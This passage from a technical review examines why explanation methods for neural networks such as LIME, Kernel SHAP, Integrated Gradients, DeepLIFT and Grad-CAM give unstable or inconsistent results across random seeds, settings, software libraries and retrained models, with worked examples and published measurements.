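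The theorems on convergence do not help a user choose a sample size. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the coefficients stabilize once $n$ exceeds a bound proportional to $d^7e^{4/\nu^2}$, where $d$ is the number of superpixels and $\nu$ the kernel width. With 60 superpixels and the default width, these two factors alone exceed $10^{40}$. The simple calculation above is a far better guide to how many samples to use.

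More samples do not reduce $s$ either, because it comes mostly from interactions between superpixels that no linear model can express. With enough samples, a user can therefore estimate a surrogate very precisely even though it fits badly, and should report the quality of the fit along with the agreement between runs.

### Stabilised versions of LIME

S-LIME chooses the number of samples automatically. It applies to versions of LIME that add features to the surrogate one at a time, each time taking the one that correlates best with the part of the output still unexplained. Before accepting a feature, it tests whether a fresh sample would probably put the same candidate ahead of the runner-up. If the test gives a $p$-value of $p_n$ instead of the required $\alpha$, the software increases the sample from $n$ to

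$$n'=n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_{p_n}}\right)^2,$$

where $Z_q$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $q$. The test compares one random run with another, so it demands about twice as many samples as a comparison with the true order. For the two superpixels above, that would be roughly 39,000.

Zhou and colleagues tried S-LIME on a recurrent network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements at 24 time points, which gives 600 features. Over 20 runs on each of two patients, the Jaccard index for the top five features was 0.26 and 0.18 with ordinary LIME, and 1.0 and 0.78 with S-LIME. However, LIME used 1,000 samples while S-LIME could use up to 100,000, so the comparison mainly confirms that more samples help. S-LIME's test adds a way to tell when to stop sampling, although two features with equal effects will always make it reach the sample limit. If a linear model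 with a few features does not suit a recurrent network, as Zhou and colleagues warn it may not, S-LIME would reliably return a poor approximation.

BayLIME stabilises the result with prior knowledge. In the simplest case, with one standardised feature and equal sample weights, its coefficient is

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\alpha n}\,\mu_0+\frac{\alpha n}{\lambda+\alpha n}\,\hat\beta,$$

where $\hat\beta$ is the estimate from the samples, $\mu_0$ the prior estimate, and $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ express confidence in the prior and the samples. With $\lambda/\alpha=200$ and $n=100$, the prior supplies two thirds of the answer. The prior is the same in every run, so agreement has to improve whether or not the prior is right. Without an informative prior, Zhao and colleagues found BayLIME indistinguishable from LIME, and they acknowledge that a bad prior could make it "consistently and robustly bad".

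They also tested it on networks with a backdoor, a small image pattern that triggers a chosen wrong answer, so they knew which region an explanation should highlight. A separate backdoor detector supplied the prior. The explanation's overlap with the true pattern rose from 0.385 to 0.406 on one network and from 0.599 to 0.637 on the other. The gains are modest, but unlike agreement between runs, overlap measures whether the explanation is right.

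GLIME builds LIME's weighting kernel into the sampling. Its binomial version draws copies near the original more often and weights them all equally, whereas LIME hides half of the superpixels and then gives most copies tiny weights. On ResNet-18, Tan and colleagues found that LIME's top-20 Jaccard index between seeds was about 0.4 after more than 2,000 samples, while GLIME was stable with 200 to 400. In *SAM* (2020), Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen had also found that LIME's results depend on the seed.

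This result is doubtful for the binomial version, whose formula keeps each superpixel visible with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$. At the width $\sigma=0.25$ used in the comparison, the chance of hiding a given superpixel is about one in nine million. If the experiment followed this formula, 400 copies of an image with 40 superpixels would almost certainly all be identical to the original. The regression would then give every superpixel the same coefficient regardless of the seed, so the explanation would be perfectly stable but contain no information. Comparisons at $\sigma=1$ are more informative because the formula hides 27% of the superpixels at that width. Tan and colleagues report that GLIME also needed fewer samples than LIME at larger widths.

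Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the image instead of hiding parts of it. The user no longer has to choose a replacement colour, and the samples stay closer to the original. But like SmoothGrad, it measures how the network responds to small changes in the pixels, not how it responds when an object disappears. The user still has to choose the type and amount of noise, and Tan and colleagues found that the best choice depends on the size of the neighbourhood to be explained.

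None of the three methods deals with deliberate deception: people can build models that mislead explainers of this kind.

### Kernel SHAP's approximations

Kernel SHAP has no kernel width to choose, but its result is exact only if the regression covers all $2^d$ coalitions, or combinations of visible and hidden features, where $d$ is the number of features. For 60 superpixels there are about $1.2\times10^{18}$ coalitions, and evaluating them all at 1,000 a second would take 37 million years.

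The software uses a sample instead, in which very small and very large coalitions matter most. With 60 superpixels, the 120 coalitions that contain either a single superpixel or all but one carry 22% of the total weight, so it is worth evaluating all of them. The other 78% is spread over the remaining $10^{18}$ coalitions, and even a large sample covers only a tiny fraction of these.

Fitting the surrogate to only some of the coalitions can give credit to a feature that the function doesn't use. Suppose the earlier example $f=x_1x_2$ has an unused third feature. At the input $(1,1,1)$, the exact Shapley values are $(0.5,0.5,0)$. With three features, all six coalitions other than the empty and full ones have equal weight. If the sample contains only $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$, $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$, and the regression requires the attributions to add up to the full change in output, which is 1, the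 best fit is $(0.6,0.2,0.2)$. The unused third feature receives as much credit as the essential second feature. The attributions still add up to 1, so a completeness check would not reveal the error, but a rerun with a different sample might.

Filling in the absent features introduces a separate approximation that sampling more coalitions cannot remove. Sarpong and Commey distinguish an interventional value function, which replaces absent features with reference values, from a conditional one, which averages over values that are plausible given the features present. Suppose a model outputs $x_1$, the data always contain an identical copy $x_2$, and both features average 0 but equal 1 for the input being explained. The interventional version gives $x_1$ all the credit, which matches what the model computes but relies on inputs where $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, and these never occur in the data.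 The conditional version avoids such inputs, but it gives each feature ½ because $x_2$ alone is enough to determine the output, so a feature the model does not use receives credit. Both versions can be computed exactly, so two SHAP results may disagree without any sampling error. SHAP rankings can also change when the model is retrained.

### Surrogates for text and language models

For text, the features are usually words, and LIME removes some of them from each copy of the text. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives the coefficients that LIME converges to as the number of samples grows, and finds them meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. It leaves more complex models to future work, so it does not justify applying LIME to a transformer.

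Language models make several of the earlier problems worse. A 2,000-word prompt has 2,000 coefficients, and 1,000 copies are too few to determine them all without the ridge penalty. A user can treat whole sentences as features, as superpixels group pixels, but the explanation cannot identify which word mattered. Deleting half of the words also produces text unlike almost anything in the training data. Finally, the regression needs a number, so the user has to choose one to represent the model's text output, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. A different choice can lead to a different explanation of the same response.

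## Fixing the settings and the software

Two people can apply the same method to the same network and image and get different heatmaps, because the name of a method doesn't specify all its settings. Some settings only control how closely the software approximates a well-defined result. Integrated Gradients replaces an integral with a sum, for example, and SmoothGrad averages over perhaps 50 noisy copies of the image instead of all possible ones. A user can increase the number of steps or copies until the map stops changing. Other settings, such as SmoothGrad's noise level, the patch size and the baseline, define the result itself, and more computing can't show which values are right.

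### How much the settings change a map

*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) studied seven methods. Five were LIME, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient and gradient times input; the last two have no settings to vary. The other two methods hide parts of the image. Sliding Patch is occlusion with a square patch. Meaningful Perturbation uses gradient descent to search for the smallest area that, when blurred, brings the class probability close to zero.

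Bansal and colleagues applied these methods to GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, each in an ordinary and an adversarially robust version. The robust versions were trained to keep their predictions under small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels. All four networks classified the 1,735 ImageNet test images correctly. For each image, they made a reference map, changed one setting and compared the new map with the reference. The table shows the average SSIM.

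| Method and setting | Reference | Alternatives | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | Robust GoogLeNet | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, random seed | 0 | 1 to 4 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Meaningful Perturbation, random seed | 0 | 1 to 4 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| SmoothGrad, noisy copies | 50 | 100 to 800 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Sliding Patch, width in pixels | 29 | 5 to 53 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
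| Sliding Patch, width in pixels | 53 | 52 and 54 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

LIME scored lowest on ordinary networks even though only its random seed changed, so the low score comes from sampling error in the random copies. A third measure, which compares the outlines in two maps, gave LIME high scores. Bansal and colleagues suspect this is because every run uses the same superpixels, so the maps share borders even when the importance scores inside them differ.

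Meaningful Perturbation depends on the seed only when it starts from a random mask. The original code starts from a circular mask that already suppresses the class probability by 99%. This makes runs repeatable but favours a particular kind of answer. The circular mask suits ImageNet because most of its photographs have the object in the middle.

The patch width affects what Sliding Patch can detect. Bansal and colleagues placed a tennis ball on an empty 224×224-pixel image. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps because they hid too little of it. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the patch, because a patch of width $p$ completely hides a ball of width $s$ from $p-s+1$ positions in each direction. That is 11 positions for a 29-pixel patch and 35 for a 53-pixel patch, so the larger patch marks an area almost twice as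 wide as the ball. A user who doesn't know the size of the relevant object therefore can't infer it from one map.

As the blur radius in Meaningful Perturbation rose from 5 to 30, maps for the ordinary ResNet-50 became more scattered, while those for the robust version became smoother and more concentrated. The optimisation settled within about 10 steps on the robust network but kept fluctuating on the ordinary one. For one photograph of a couch, the ordinary network's mask looked stable after 209, 379 and 409 steps but noisy after 289, 309 and 319, close to the default stopping point of 300.

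Robust networks gave more stable maps for the gradient-based methods, but not consistently for Sliding Patch or LIME. This is probably because the networks were trained on images with small pixel changes, not images with whole regions removed. Explaining a robust network is also no substitute for explaining an ordinary one. Robust networks are less accurate too. The robust ResNet-50 classified 56.3% of ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 75.6% for the ordinary one.

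A user also shouldn't simply choose the settings that produce the most agreement, because smoothing can create agreement between explanations that ought to differ. Bansal and colleagues compared SmoothGrad maps of the ordinary ResNet-50 with plain gradients of the robust one. The SSIM rose by a factor of up to 1.4 as they added noisy copies. Using guided backpropagation on the ordinary network raised it from 0.239 to 0.377. The SSIM rose in both cases even though the two networks had not become any more alike.

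### Why dataset averages hide the instability

Papers usually report a method's average score over a dataset. Bansal and colleagues used three such scores. Localisation error measures how poorly the map locates the main object. Deletion measures how the class probability falls as the highest-scoring pixels are removed, and insertion measures how it rises as those pixels are added to an empty image.

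For individual images, these scores varied considerably with the settings. The localisation error had an average standard deviation equal to 51% of its mean on ordinary networks and 31% on robust ones. On ResNet-50, changing the patch width by a single pixel left the maps almost identical (SSIM 0.96), but the localisation error still varied, with a mean of 0.46 and a standard deviation of 0.12. The paper's text gives this variation as about 10% of the mean, but its table implies about 25%.

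Much of the variation disappears in an average. If a new seed changes each image's score independently with standard deviation $s$, the average over $N$ images changes with standard deviation

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt N}.$$

LIME's insertion score on ResNet-50 averaged 0.72, with a standard deviation of 0.042 between seeds for a single image. Averaging over 1,735 images divides that deviation by $\sqrt N$, about 42, so the mean would vary by only about 0.001. A published mean score could therefore look reproducible even if the explanations behind it changed from run to run.

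Bansal and colleagues say in summary that some settings cause up to 10 times more variation in accuracy than others, but their detailed results contain larger ratios. For the insertion score, changing LIME's number of superpixels caused 130.5 times as much variation as changing its seed. For Meaningful Perturbation, changing the number of steps caused 74 times as much variation as changing the seed, and changing the blur radius caused 16.6 times as much.

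All of these ratios come from dataset averages, and averaging reduces the effect of the seed by a factor of about 42. Undoing that reduction gives a better idea of the seed's effect on a single image.

| Setting, compared with the seed | Ratio in dataset averages | Approximate ratio for one image |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, number of superpixels | 130.5 | 3.1 |
| Meaningful Perturbation, number of steps | 74 | 1.8 |
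| Meaningful Perturbation, blur radius | 16.6 | 0.4 |

The last column assumes that the seed affects each image independently. It also counts only the part of a setting's effect that is common to all images, because changes that help some images and harm others cancel in the average. Still, it shows that a seed can barely affect a benchmark score but matter a great deal to someone who needs one explanation. Studies should therefore report the variation for individual images as well as the average score.

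### Choosing a baseline

Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by $x_i-x'_i$, the pixel's difference from the baseline. If the baseline is black, this factor is zero for black pixels, so they get zero attribution however much the network relies on them. The same happens to white pixels with a white baseline.

Suppose a network detects dark moles and its output for one pixel is $f(x)=1-x$, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The pixel is black, so the output is 1.

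| Baseline | Output on the baseline | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 1 | 0 |
| Grey (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| White (1) | 0 | 1 |

Completeness holds in every row because the attribution equals the change in output, so users can't choose a baseline by checking for completeness. The comparison differs with each baseline, and a black one is a poor choice if darkness is the evidence.

A baseline of zeros may represent black or another colour, depending on the preprocessing. For many image networks, the software first subtracts the average colour of the training data from each image. For ImageNet, this average is about 0.49, 0.46 and 0.41 for red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 1, so a baseline of zeros is a medium grey. If a library defaults to a baseline of zeros, the meaning of the explanation depends on the preprocessing. A paper should therefore state both the baseline's values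 and the preprocessing.

In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, Koenen and Wright (2023) suggest the background colour or a blurred copy of the image as alternatives. A blurred copy keeps the overall layout but hardly differs from the original inside a large patch of uniform colour, so that patch receives almost no credit.

Another option is to average over many baselines taken from real data. Expected Gradients does this for Integrated Gradients, and DeepSHAP does it for DeepLIFT. With baselines spread evenly between black and white, the black pixel in the example receives 0.5 on average. These methods are slower and need a representative set of baselines. Sampling the baselines makes the result depend on a random seed again.

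### Shifting the data by a constant

An experiment in Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, shows how much can depend on the baseline. It compares two networks that make identical predictions from differently encoded images:

1. Train a dense network with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs on the MNIST digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white).
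2. Add a constant $m=-1$ to every pixel, so that black becomes −1 and white becomes 0.
3. Copy the network and change only the biases of its first layer, from $b_1$ to $b_2=b_1-w^Tm$.
4. Check that the shift cancels: $w^T(x+m)+b_1-w^Tm=w^Tx+b_1$. Every later layer then receives the same numbers as before, so the outputs and gradients are identical. Both networks classify 98.3% of the digits correctly.
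5. Explain the same digit with both networks and compare the maps.

Plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave the same map for both networks, but gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gave different maps. SmoothGrad behaved like whichever method it averaged.

A pixel with a gradient of 2 shows why gradient times input changes. In the first encoding, the pixel receives an attribution of 2 if white and 0 if black. In the second, it receives 0 if white and −2 if black. The nonzero attributions have moved from the pen stroke to the background, even though the network classifies the digit exactly as before.

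Kindermans and colleagues conclude that a reliable method should satisfy "input invariance", meaning that its explanation should stay the same when a transformation of the data leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Implementation invariance does not cover this case, because the two networks compute different functions of their inputs. Integrated Gradients satisfies implementation invariance but fails input invariance with a baseline of zeros.

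The natural reply is that the baseline should shift with the data. Zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second, so the two maps compare the digit with different images. Since $f_2(x+m)=f_1(x)$ for every $x$, the path from $x'+m$ to $x+m$ in the second network passes through the same activations as the path from $x'$ to $x$ in the first. The difference between input and baseline is also the same, so

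$$\mathrm{IG}(f_2,\,x+m,\,x'+m)=\mathrm{IG}(f_1,\,x,\,x').$$

Kindermans and colleagues confirmed this for a black baseline, which they defined as an image filled with the lowest pixel value after the shift.

They then broke that remedy by adding a faint picture instead of a single number. When $m$ was a checkerboard, an image filled with the lowest value no longer corresponded to the original black image, and the checkerboard appeared in the explanation. For a more striking example, they drew a cat, $\hat s$, and calculated the shift that would make gradient times input display it:

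$$m=\frac{\hat s}{\partial f_1/\partial x}-x.$$

The shift was limited to 0.3 in either direction to keep the digit visible. Gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with either baseline all showed a cat as the explanation for a digit.

The equation for the shifted baseline still holds for these pictures, so a user of Integrated Gradients who knows $m$ can add it to the baseline and recover the original map. Gradient times input and LRP have no baseline to adjust, so their users have to convert the data back to a fixed encoding before explaining the network. Kindermans and colleagues caution that such normalisation will not undo every transformation. PatternAttribution passed all their tests without adjustment because it estimates its reference point from the covariance of the data, which a constant shift does not change.

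Different laboratories encode pixels from 0 to 1, from −1 to 1, or relative to an average, so they could train equivalent networks and publish different gradient-times-input maps. These differences arise in ordinary work, whereas nobody would add a cat to their data by accident. A cat would also be easy to see in an image explanation, but a similar distortion in the explanation of an audio or text model would be much harder to notice.

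### Differences between libraries

Koenen and Wright tested innsight, their R package of attribution methods, against five Python libraries. They generated 1,600 small, untrained networks from 32 architectures and compared the attributions for 16 random inputs per network. Most results agreed to within $10^{-6}$, a difference they accepted as rounding error. Koenen and Wright traced the main exceptions to specific causes.

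| Method | Library that differed from innsight | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | deeplift | Evaluates the gradient in the middle of each step instead of at its end |
| DeepLIFT, basic rule | Several, by up to $10^{-3}$ | Rounding where a tanh function is nearly flat |
| DeepSHAP | shap | Treats max-pooling layers differently |
| LRP-$\alpha\beta$ | iNNvestigate | Treats the bias differently |
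| LRP | Captum, iNNvestigate | Use only LRP-0 for average-pooling layers |

The first difference shrinks as the number of steps grows. For the earlier example $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ between 0 and 2, the exact attribution is 1. Evaluating the gradient at the end of each step gives 0.90 with 20 steps and 0.96 with 50, while evaluating it at the midpoint gives 1.00 in both cases.

More computation does not fix the problem with the bias. Koenen and Wright isolated this problem using a single unit with a weight of 1, a bias of −0.25 and an input of 1, which outputs 0.75. LRP-$\alpha_1\beta_0$ should ignore the negative bias and assign the full 0.75 to the input. iNNvestigate assigned 1 to the input, probably because it included the bias in the sum of positive contributions: $\frac{1}{1-0.25}\times0.75=1$.

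Notation can also cause errors. Koenen and Wright define the LRP-$\alpha\beta$ rule with $\alpha+\beta=1$, whereas the usual LRP papers use $\alpha-\beta=1$, so LRP-$\alpha_2\beta_1$ has $\beta=-1$ in their version. Their default of $\alpha=0.5$ is not one of the common variants under either convention.

The test covered small networks with dense, convolutional and pooling layers, so it does not show that the libraries agree on a ResNet or a transformer. In *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger discrepancy. They trained a convolutional network to detect right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, from 12-channel ECG recordings, and it classified 97% of the test recordings correctly.

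TSInterpret, which uses the PyTorch library Captum, and SIGN-XAI-2, which uses Zennit, both computed Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros and 50 steps. Over 443 recordings, the mean Spearman correlation between their explanations was −0.14, and no recording reached 0.5. The Jaccard index for the top 5% of scores averaged 0.26. In the illustrated example, only the Zennit-based explanation highlighted the M-shaped wave typical of the condition. This makes that explanation more medically plausible, but it does not prove that the network relied on the wave.

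The other four methods that could be compared gave identical explanations in both frameworks once the settings matched. These were the plain gradient, occlusion, the deconvnet and feature ablation, which replaces features and records the change in output. The agreement suggests both frameworks were explaining the same network, inputs and class.

Peter and colleagues don't explain the mismatch, but other evidence narrows down the cause. The error from using 50 steps is far too small to reverse a ranking. Captum and Zennit also matched innsight on Integrated Gradients in Koenen and Wright's test, so the fault may be in the code that the two frameworks add around these libraries. One possible cause is the use of Zennit's composites. Anders and colleagues explain that Zennit normally computes Integrated Gradients from the ordinary gradient, but if the user supplies a composite, its LRP rules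 change that gradient and the result mixes two methods.

The numbers also fit a disagreement about signs. A Jaccard index of 0.26 means the two top sets share about 41% of their members, eight times as many as expected by chance, even though the overall rankings are slightly negatively correlated. If one framework returned absolute values and the other signed ones, and positive and negative scores were equally common, the correlation would be 0 and the Jaccard index ⅓. A surplus of large negative scores would lower both. Omitting the factor $x_i-x'_i$ could have a similar effect, because an ECG signal goes above and below zero. Comparing the absolute values of the two maps would quickly test the first explanation.

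Repeating the study exactly would require the code, because the paper describes a 10% test split of 3,316 recordings, which would be 332 cases, not 443. Only five methods and one evaluation score were available in more than one framework, so the comparison shows that large discrepancies occur but not how common they are.

### What hook-based software can miss

Captum, Zennit and shap implement modified backpropagation with hooks, functions that they attach to a network's layers to change the signal on its way back. If the network's code calls the ReLU function directly instead of creating a ReLU layer, the hook has no layer object to attach to, and the ordinary gradient passes through unchanged.

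Captum's *FAQ* warns that DeepLIFT, guided backpropagation and the deconvnet do not work properly on such networks. For example, for $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, DeepLIFT should give an attribution of 1, but without the hook it uses the gradient at 2 and gives 0. The program may produce a map without showing an error message. More recent Captum source code includes a DeepLIFT rule for operations on tensors, so the restriction may depend on the version.

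The FAQ also advises against using one layer object more than once in a network explained with DeepLIFT. For example, for $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-1)$ at $x=3$ with a baseline of 0, the ratio of output change to input change is 1 at the first ReLU and ⅔ at the second, so the attribution is $1\times\tfrac23\times3=2$, the full change in output. If both ReLUs are the same object and the hook stores only its last use, the software applies ⅔ twice and gets $\tfrac43$. Models compiled with PyTorch's JIT compiler do not support hooks.

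Some versions of a method are hard to implement with hooks. For example, DeepLIFT has a second rule for nonlinearities, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. Suppose a ReLU receives 3 from one input and −2 from another, with a baseline of zeros, so its output is 1. The basic rule, Rescale, multiplies both contributions by the ratio of output to total input, which is 1, and gives attributions of 3 and −2. RevealCancel averages each contribution's effect with and without the other, which gives 2 and −1.

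Both results add up to 1, so a completeness check cannot distinguish them. Captum supports only Rescale, and Koenen and Wright explain that RevealCancel is awkward to implement with hooks because it depends on neighbouring layers. Their package offers RevealCancel, but switches to Rescale wherever another layer, such as batch normalisation, separates a convolution from its activation function. Two papers that report "DeepLIFT" may therefore have used different rules, and even a user who selects RevealCancel may not get it throughout the network. Folding the normalisation into the convolution first should avoid the switch.

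A completeness check is still the best way to find a missing hook. *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a tutorial from the tangermeme library, demonstrates this with a network that predicts where a protein binds to DNA, the kind of model the library is for. The tutorial compares tangermeme's version of DeepSHAP with Captum's, using the same 20 reference sequences. For the network's first output, the two versions agreed, and their attributions added up to the change in output to within about $10^{-7}$.

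The second output required an extra calculation with a softmax, which tangermeme did not recognise as nonlinear, so the sums were wrong by 0.66 to 1.40. Registering the calculation as nonlinear brought the error back to about $10^{-7}$.

The check can also report errors when the attributions are right. In the first comparison, Captum's built-in check reported errors of 2.3 to 3.8 because Captum applied a standard correction for DNA sequences, which the tutorial specified, before adding up the scores. The sum has to use the raw attributions for each reference separately.

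### Finding the source of a mismatch

When two programs disagree, it is quickest to start with the parts that every method shares and then move on to the details of the particular method:

1. **Compare the network's outputs.** Give both programs the same array of preprocessed numbers, with the network in evaluation mode. If the outputs differ by much more than rounding error, the programs are explaining different models or inputs.
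2. **Check which number they explain.** It may be a logit or a probability, and the class index may differ. The gradient of the probability $p_c$ is $p_c\bigl(\nabla z_c-\sum_jp_j\nabla z_j\bigr)$, where $z_j$ are the logits, so it subtracts evidence for other classes. Even the SAM paper defines the plain gradient with the probability in its main text and with the logit in its supplement.
3. **Compare plain gradients.** These need no baseline, special rule or random numbers. If they disagree, the explanation method is not the cause.
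4. **Share the random choices.** Save the masks, noise or reference inputs from one program and load them into the other. Using the same seed is not enough, because the programs may draw their random numbers in a different order.
5. **Compare raw attributions.** Do this before either program takes absolute values, adds up colour channels, rescales the map or enlarges it. Check whether both include the factor $x_i-x'_i$, which Captum makes optional for DeepLIFT.
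6. **Test completeness, if the method promises it.** Add up the attributions for each baseline and compare the total with the change in output. If only one program fails, look there first for an unrecognised operation or a reused layer.
7. **Double the number of steps or samples.** If the two results move closer together, at least part of the mismatch is approximation error.
8. **Reduce the network to one layer.** Work out the answer by hand for a single unit with a negative bias, then add pooling, normalisation and other layers one at a time until the programs disagree. If both match their own documentation at that point, they implement different definitions, and a paper has to name the library, its version and the rule it used.

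## Checking explanations against retrained models and other architectures

Most published heatmaps explain a single trained network. Retraining with the same architecture and data but a different random seed would produce a similarly accurate network, but its heatmaps might look quite different. Keeping the method's settings and software the same does not prevent this, because the network has changed. To find out how much an explanation depends on the training run, a user needs several trained models.

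### Running a retraining test

1. Train several models, changing only the random seed. Two are not enough. If two features are interchangeable, two models will agree on their order half of the time by luck, but five models will all agree only one time in 16.
2. Check that the models perform equally well, and compare explanations only for inputs to which they give the same label. An explanation of "cat" should differ from an explanation of "dog".
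3. Rerun the explanation method on each model with a new seed. Otherwise its sampling error will look like a difference between models.
4. Explain the same inputs with every model and measure the agreement between each pair of models. Ten models give 45 pairs.
5. Compare the result with the agreement between maps that one model produces for two unrelated images. Some methods draw similar maps for every image, so the same SSIM can be a good result for one method and a poor one for another.

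In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) used a strict version of this test. They trained 100 small networks on each of three tables of measurements and 20 recurrent networks on news articles. Networks trained on the same dataset saw the same examples in the same order, so only their initial weights differed. The researchers kept the models whose accuracy was within 5% of the best model's, which removed about half the networks for one table and almost none for the other datasets.

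Their results show why the third step has to cover every model. With Integrated Gradients, one of the 20 text models gave stable explanations with 25 integration steps, while two needed 300. Kernel SHAP with 25 samples, the default in their software, was useless on a table with 30 features because a regression cannot determine 30 coefficients from 25 samples. The average distance between two reruns was about 83,000 with 25 samples and 0.2 with 125.

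Models can disagree about details but agree on broader patterns, so measuring agreement at more than one level is useful. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) takes networks that plan delivery routes and tests whether models trained from different seeds agree on the most important stop, the three most important stops and the dominant type of constraint, such as vehicle capacity or delivery times.

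### How much saliency maps vary

The most detailed measurements for images come from Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*. They trained 30 models of each of three architectures on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. For each image, they calculated the average map $\mu$ over the 30 models and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of every pixel. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the overall size of the two:

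$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert_2}{\lVert\sigma\rVert_2},\qquad \lVert x\rVert_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_ix_i^2}.$$

The table shows the average over validation images. The SmoothGrad row applies smoothing to Integrated Gradients instead of the plain gradient.

| Method | CIFAR-10: VGG-19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | Imagenette: VGG-19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.436 | 0.555 | 0.435 | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
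| Integrated Gradients | 0.612 | 0.742 | 0.744 | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.627 | 0.789 | 0.878 | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 0.816 | 1.593 | 1.373 | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 |
| Grad-CAM, earlier layer | 0.612 | 1.112 | 0.680 | 0.748 | 1.171 | 1.253 |
| SHAP | 0.252 | 0.365 | 0.308 | 0.418 | 0.386 | 0.327 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.453 | 0.628 | 0.554 | 0.978 | 0.650 | 0.587 |
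| LIME | 0.609 | 0.772 | 0.826 | 0.919 | 0.997 | 0.982 |

An SNR below 1 means that the maps vary more between models than the size of their average. The ratio also gives a rough idea of how similar two models' maps are. If each map is the average plus independent noise, the cosine of the angle between two maps is about

$$\frac{\mathrm{SNR}^2}{1+\mathrm{SNR}^2}.$$

This is only 0.10 for SHAP on ResNet-101 and Imagenette, and 0.26 for the plain gradient on ResNet-18. An SNR of 3 would give 0.9. The 30 ResNet-18s on Imagenette were almost equally accurate, classifying between 87.4% and 89.1% of the validation images correctly.

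Grad-CAM is the only method in the table with any SNR above 1, and even its last-layer maps do not exceed 1 for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10. Part of its advantage arises because Grad-CAM normally keeps only positive values, which cannot cancel in an average. Maps of independent random values between 0 and 1 would have an SNR of about 1.7, so the two highest Grad-CAM scores, 2.4 and 3.2, are much better evidence of agreement than the scores between 1 and 1.7. Woerl and colleagues also compared the methods using SSIM, on only four images, and found a similar ranking, with LIME somewhat worse.

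An experiment with a much larger training set supports this caution about Grad-CAM. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, trained two ResNet-50s on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet images. The two models' Grad-CAM maps looked alike overall (average SSIM 0.87), but their 500 highest-scoring pixels overlapped little (Jaccard index 0.11). One cell of ResNet-50's 7×7 grid covers 1,024 pixels, so the 500 highest pixels are usually close to the map's peak, and the low overlap means that the two maps often peaked in different places.

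### Depth, width and training randomness

In the table, the plain gradient has a lower SNR on ResNet-101 than on ResNet-18, but Grad-CAM on Imagenette and LIME on CIFAR-10 have a higher SNR on the deeper network. Greater depth therefore doesn't make every method less stable. To separate the effects of depth and width, Woerl and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images. They varied the number of convolutional layers from one to four and the number of filters from 4 to 128, training 20 networks for each combination.

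The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of the gradient fell as layers were added and rose roughly with the square root of the number of filters. Wider networks average over more paths, which reduces the noise. The largest drop came from adding a nonlinearity, either ReLUs or max-pooling. A single linear layer followed by a softmax has essentially one best solution, so every training run approaches the same function and the same gradient. Nonlinear networks have many good solutions, and different runs settle on different ones. Shattered gradients may add to the variation in deep networks.

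Reusing the same initial weights removes only some of the variation in explanations between retrained models. When Woerl and colleagues started every ResNet-18 from the same weights, the SNR rose from 0.694 to 0.830. The remaining variation came from other random choices in training, such as which images went into each batch. Replacing batch normalisation with another kind barely changed the SNR (0.694 against 0.702).

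Small differences between scores may not mean much. For the gradient of a ResNet-18 on Imagenette, the same paper reports 0.589 in the main table, 0.694 in these later tests and 0.79 with a slower training procedure. The gap between the first two scores is larger than many of the gaps between architectures.

### Chest X-rays

Medical images are a harder test because doctors may treat a heatmap as evidence about a patient. Arun and colleagues trained InceptionV3 twice and DenseNet-121 once on each of two tasks, detecting pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and detecting pneumonia. For eight saliency methods, they used SSIM to compare heatmaps between the two InceptionV3 networks and between InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121.

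The models were similarly accurate as measured by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. For pneumothorax, the AUCs were 0.889 and 0.907 for the two InceptionV3s and 0.909 for DenseNet-121. For pneumonia, they were 0.936, 0.940 and 0.927.

With a threshold of 0.5, only two of the eight methods passed the retraining comparison for pneumothorax, and none passed the comparison between architectures. For pneumonia, four methods passed the retraining comparison and three passed the architecture comparison. The methods that passed at least once were Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM (which combines the two), and XRAI (which adds up Integrated Gradients over segments of the image).

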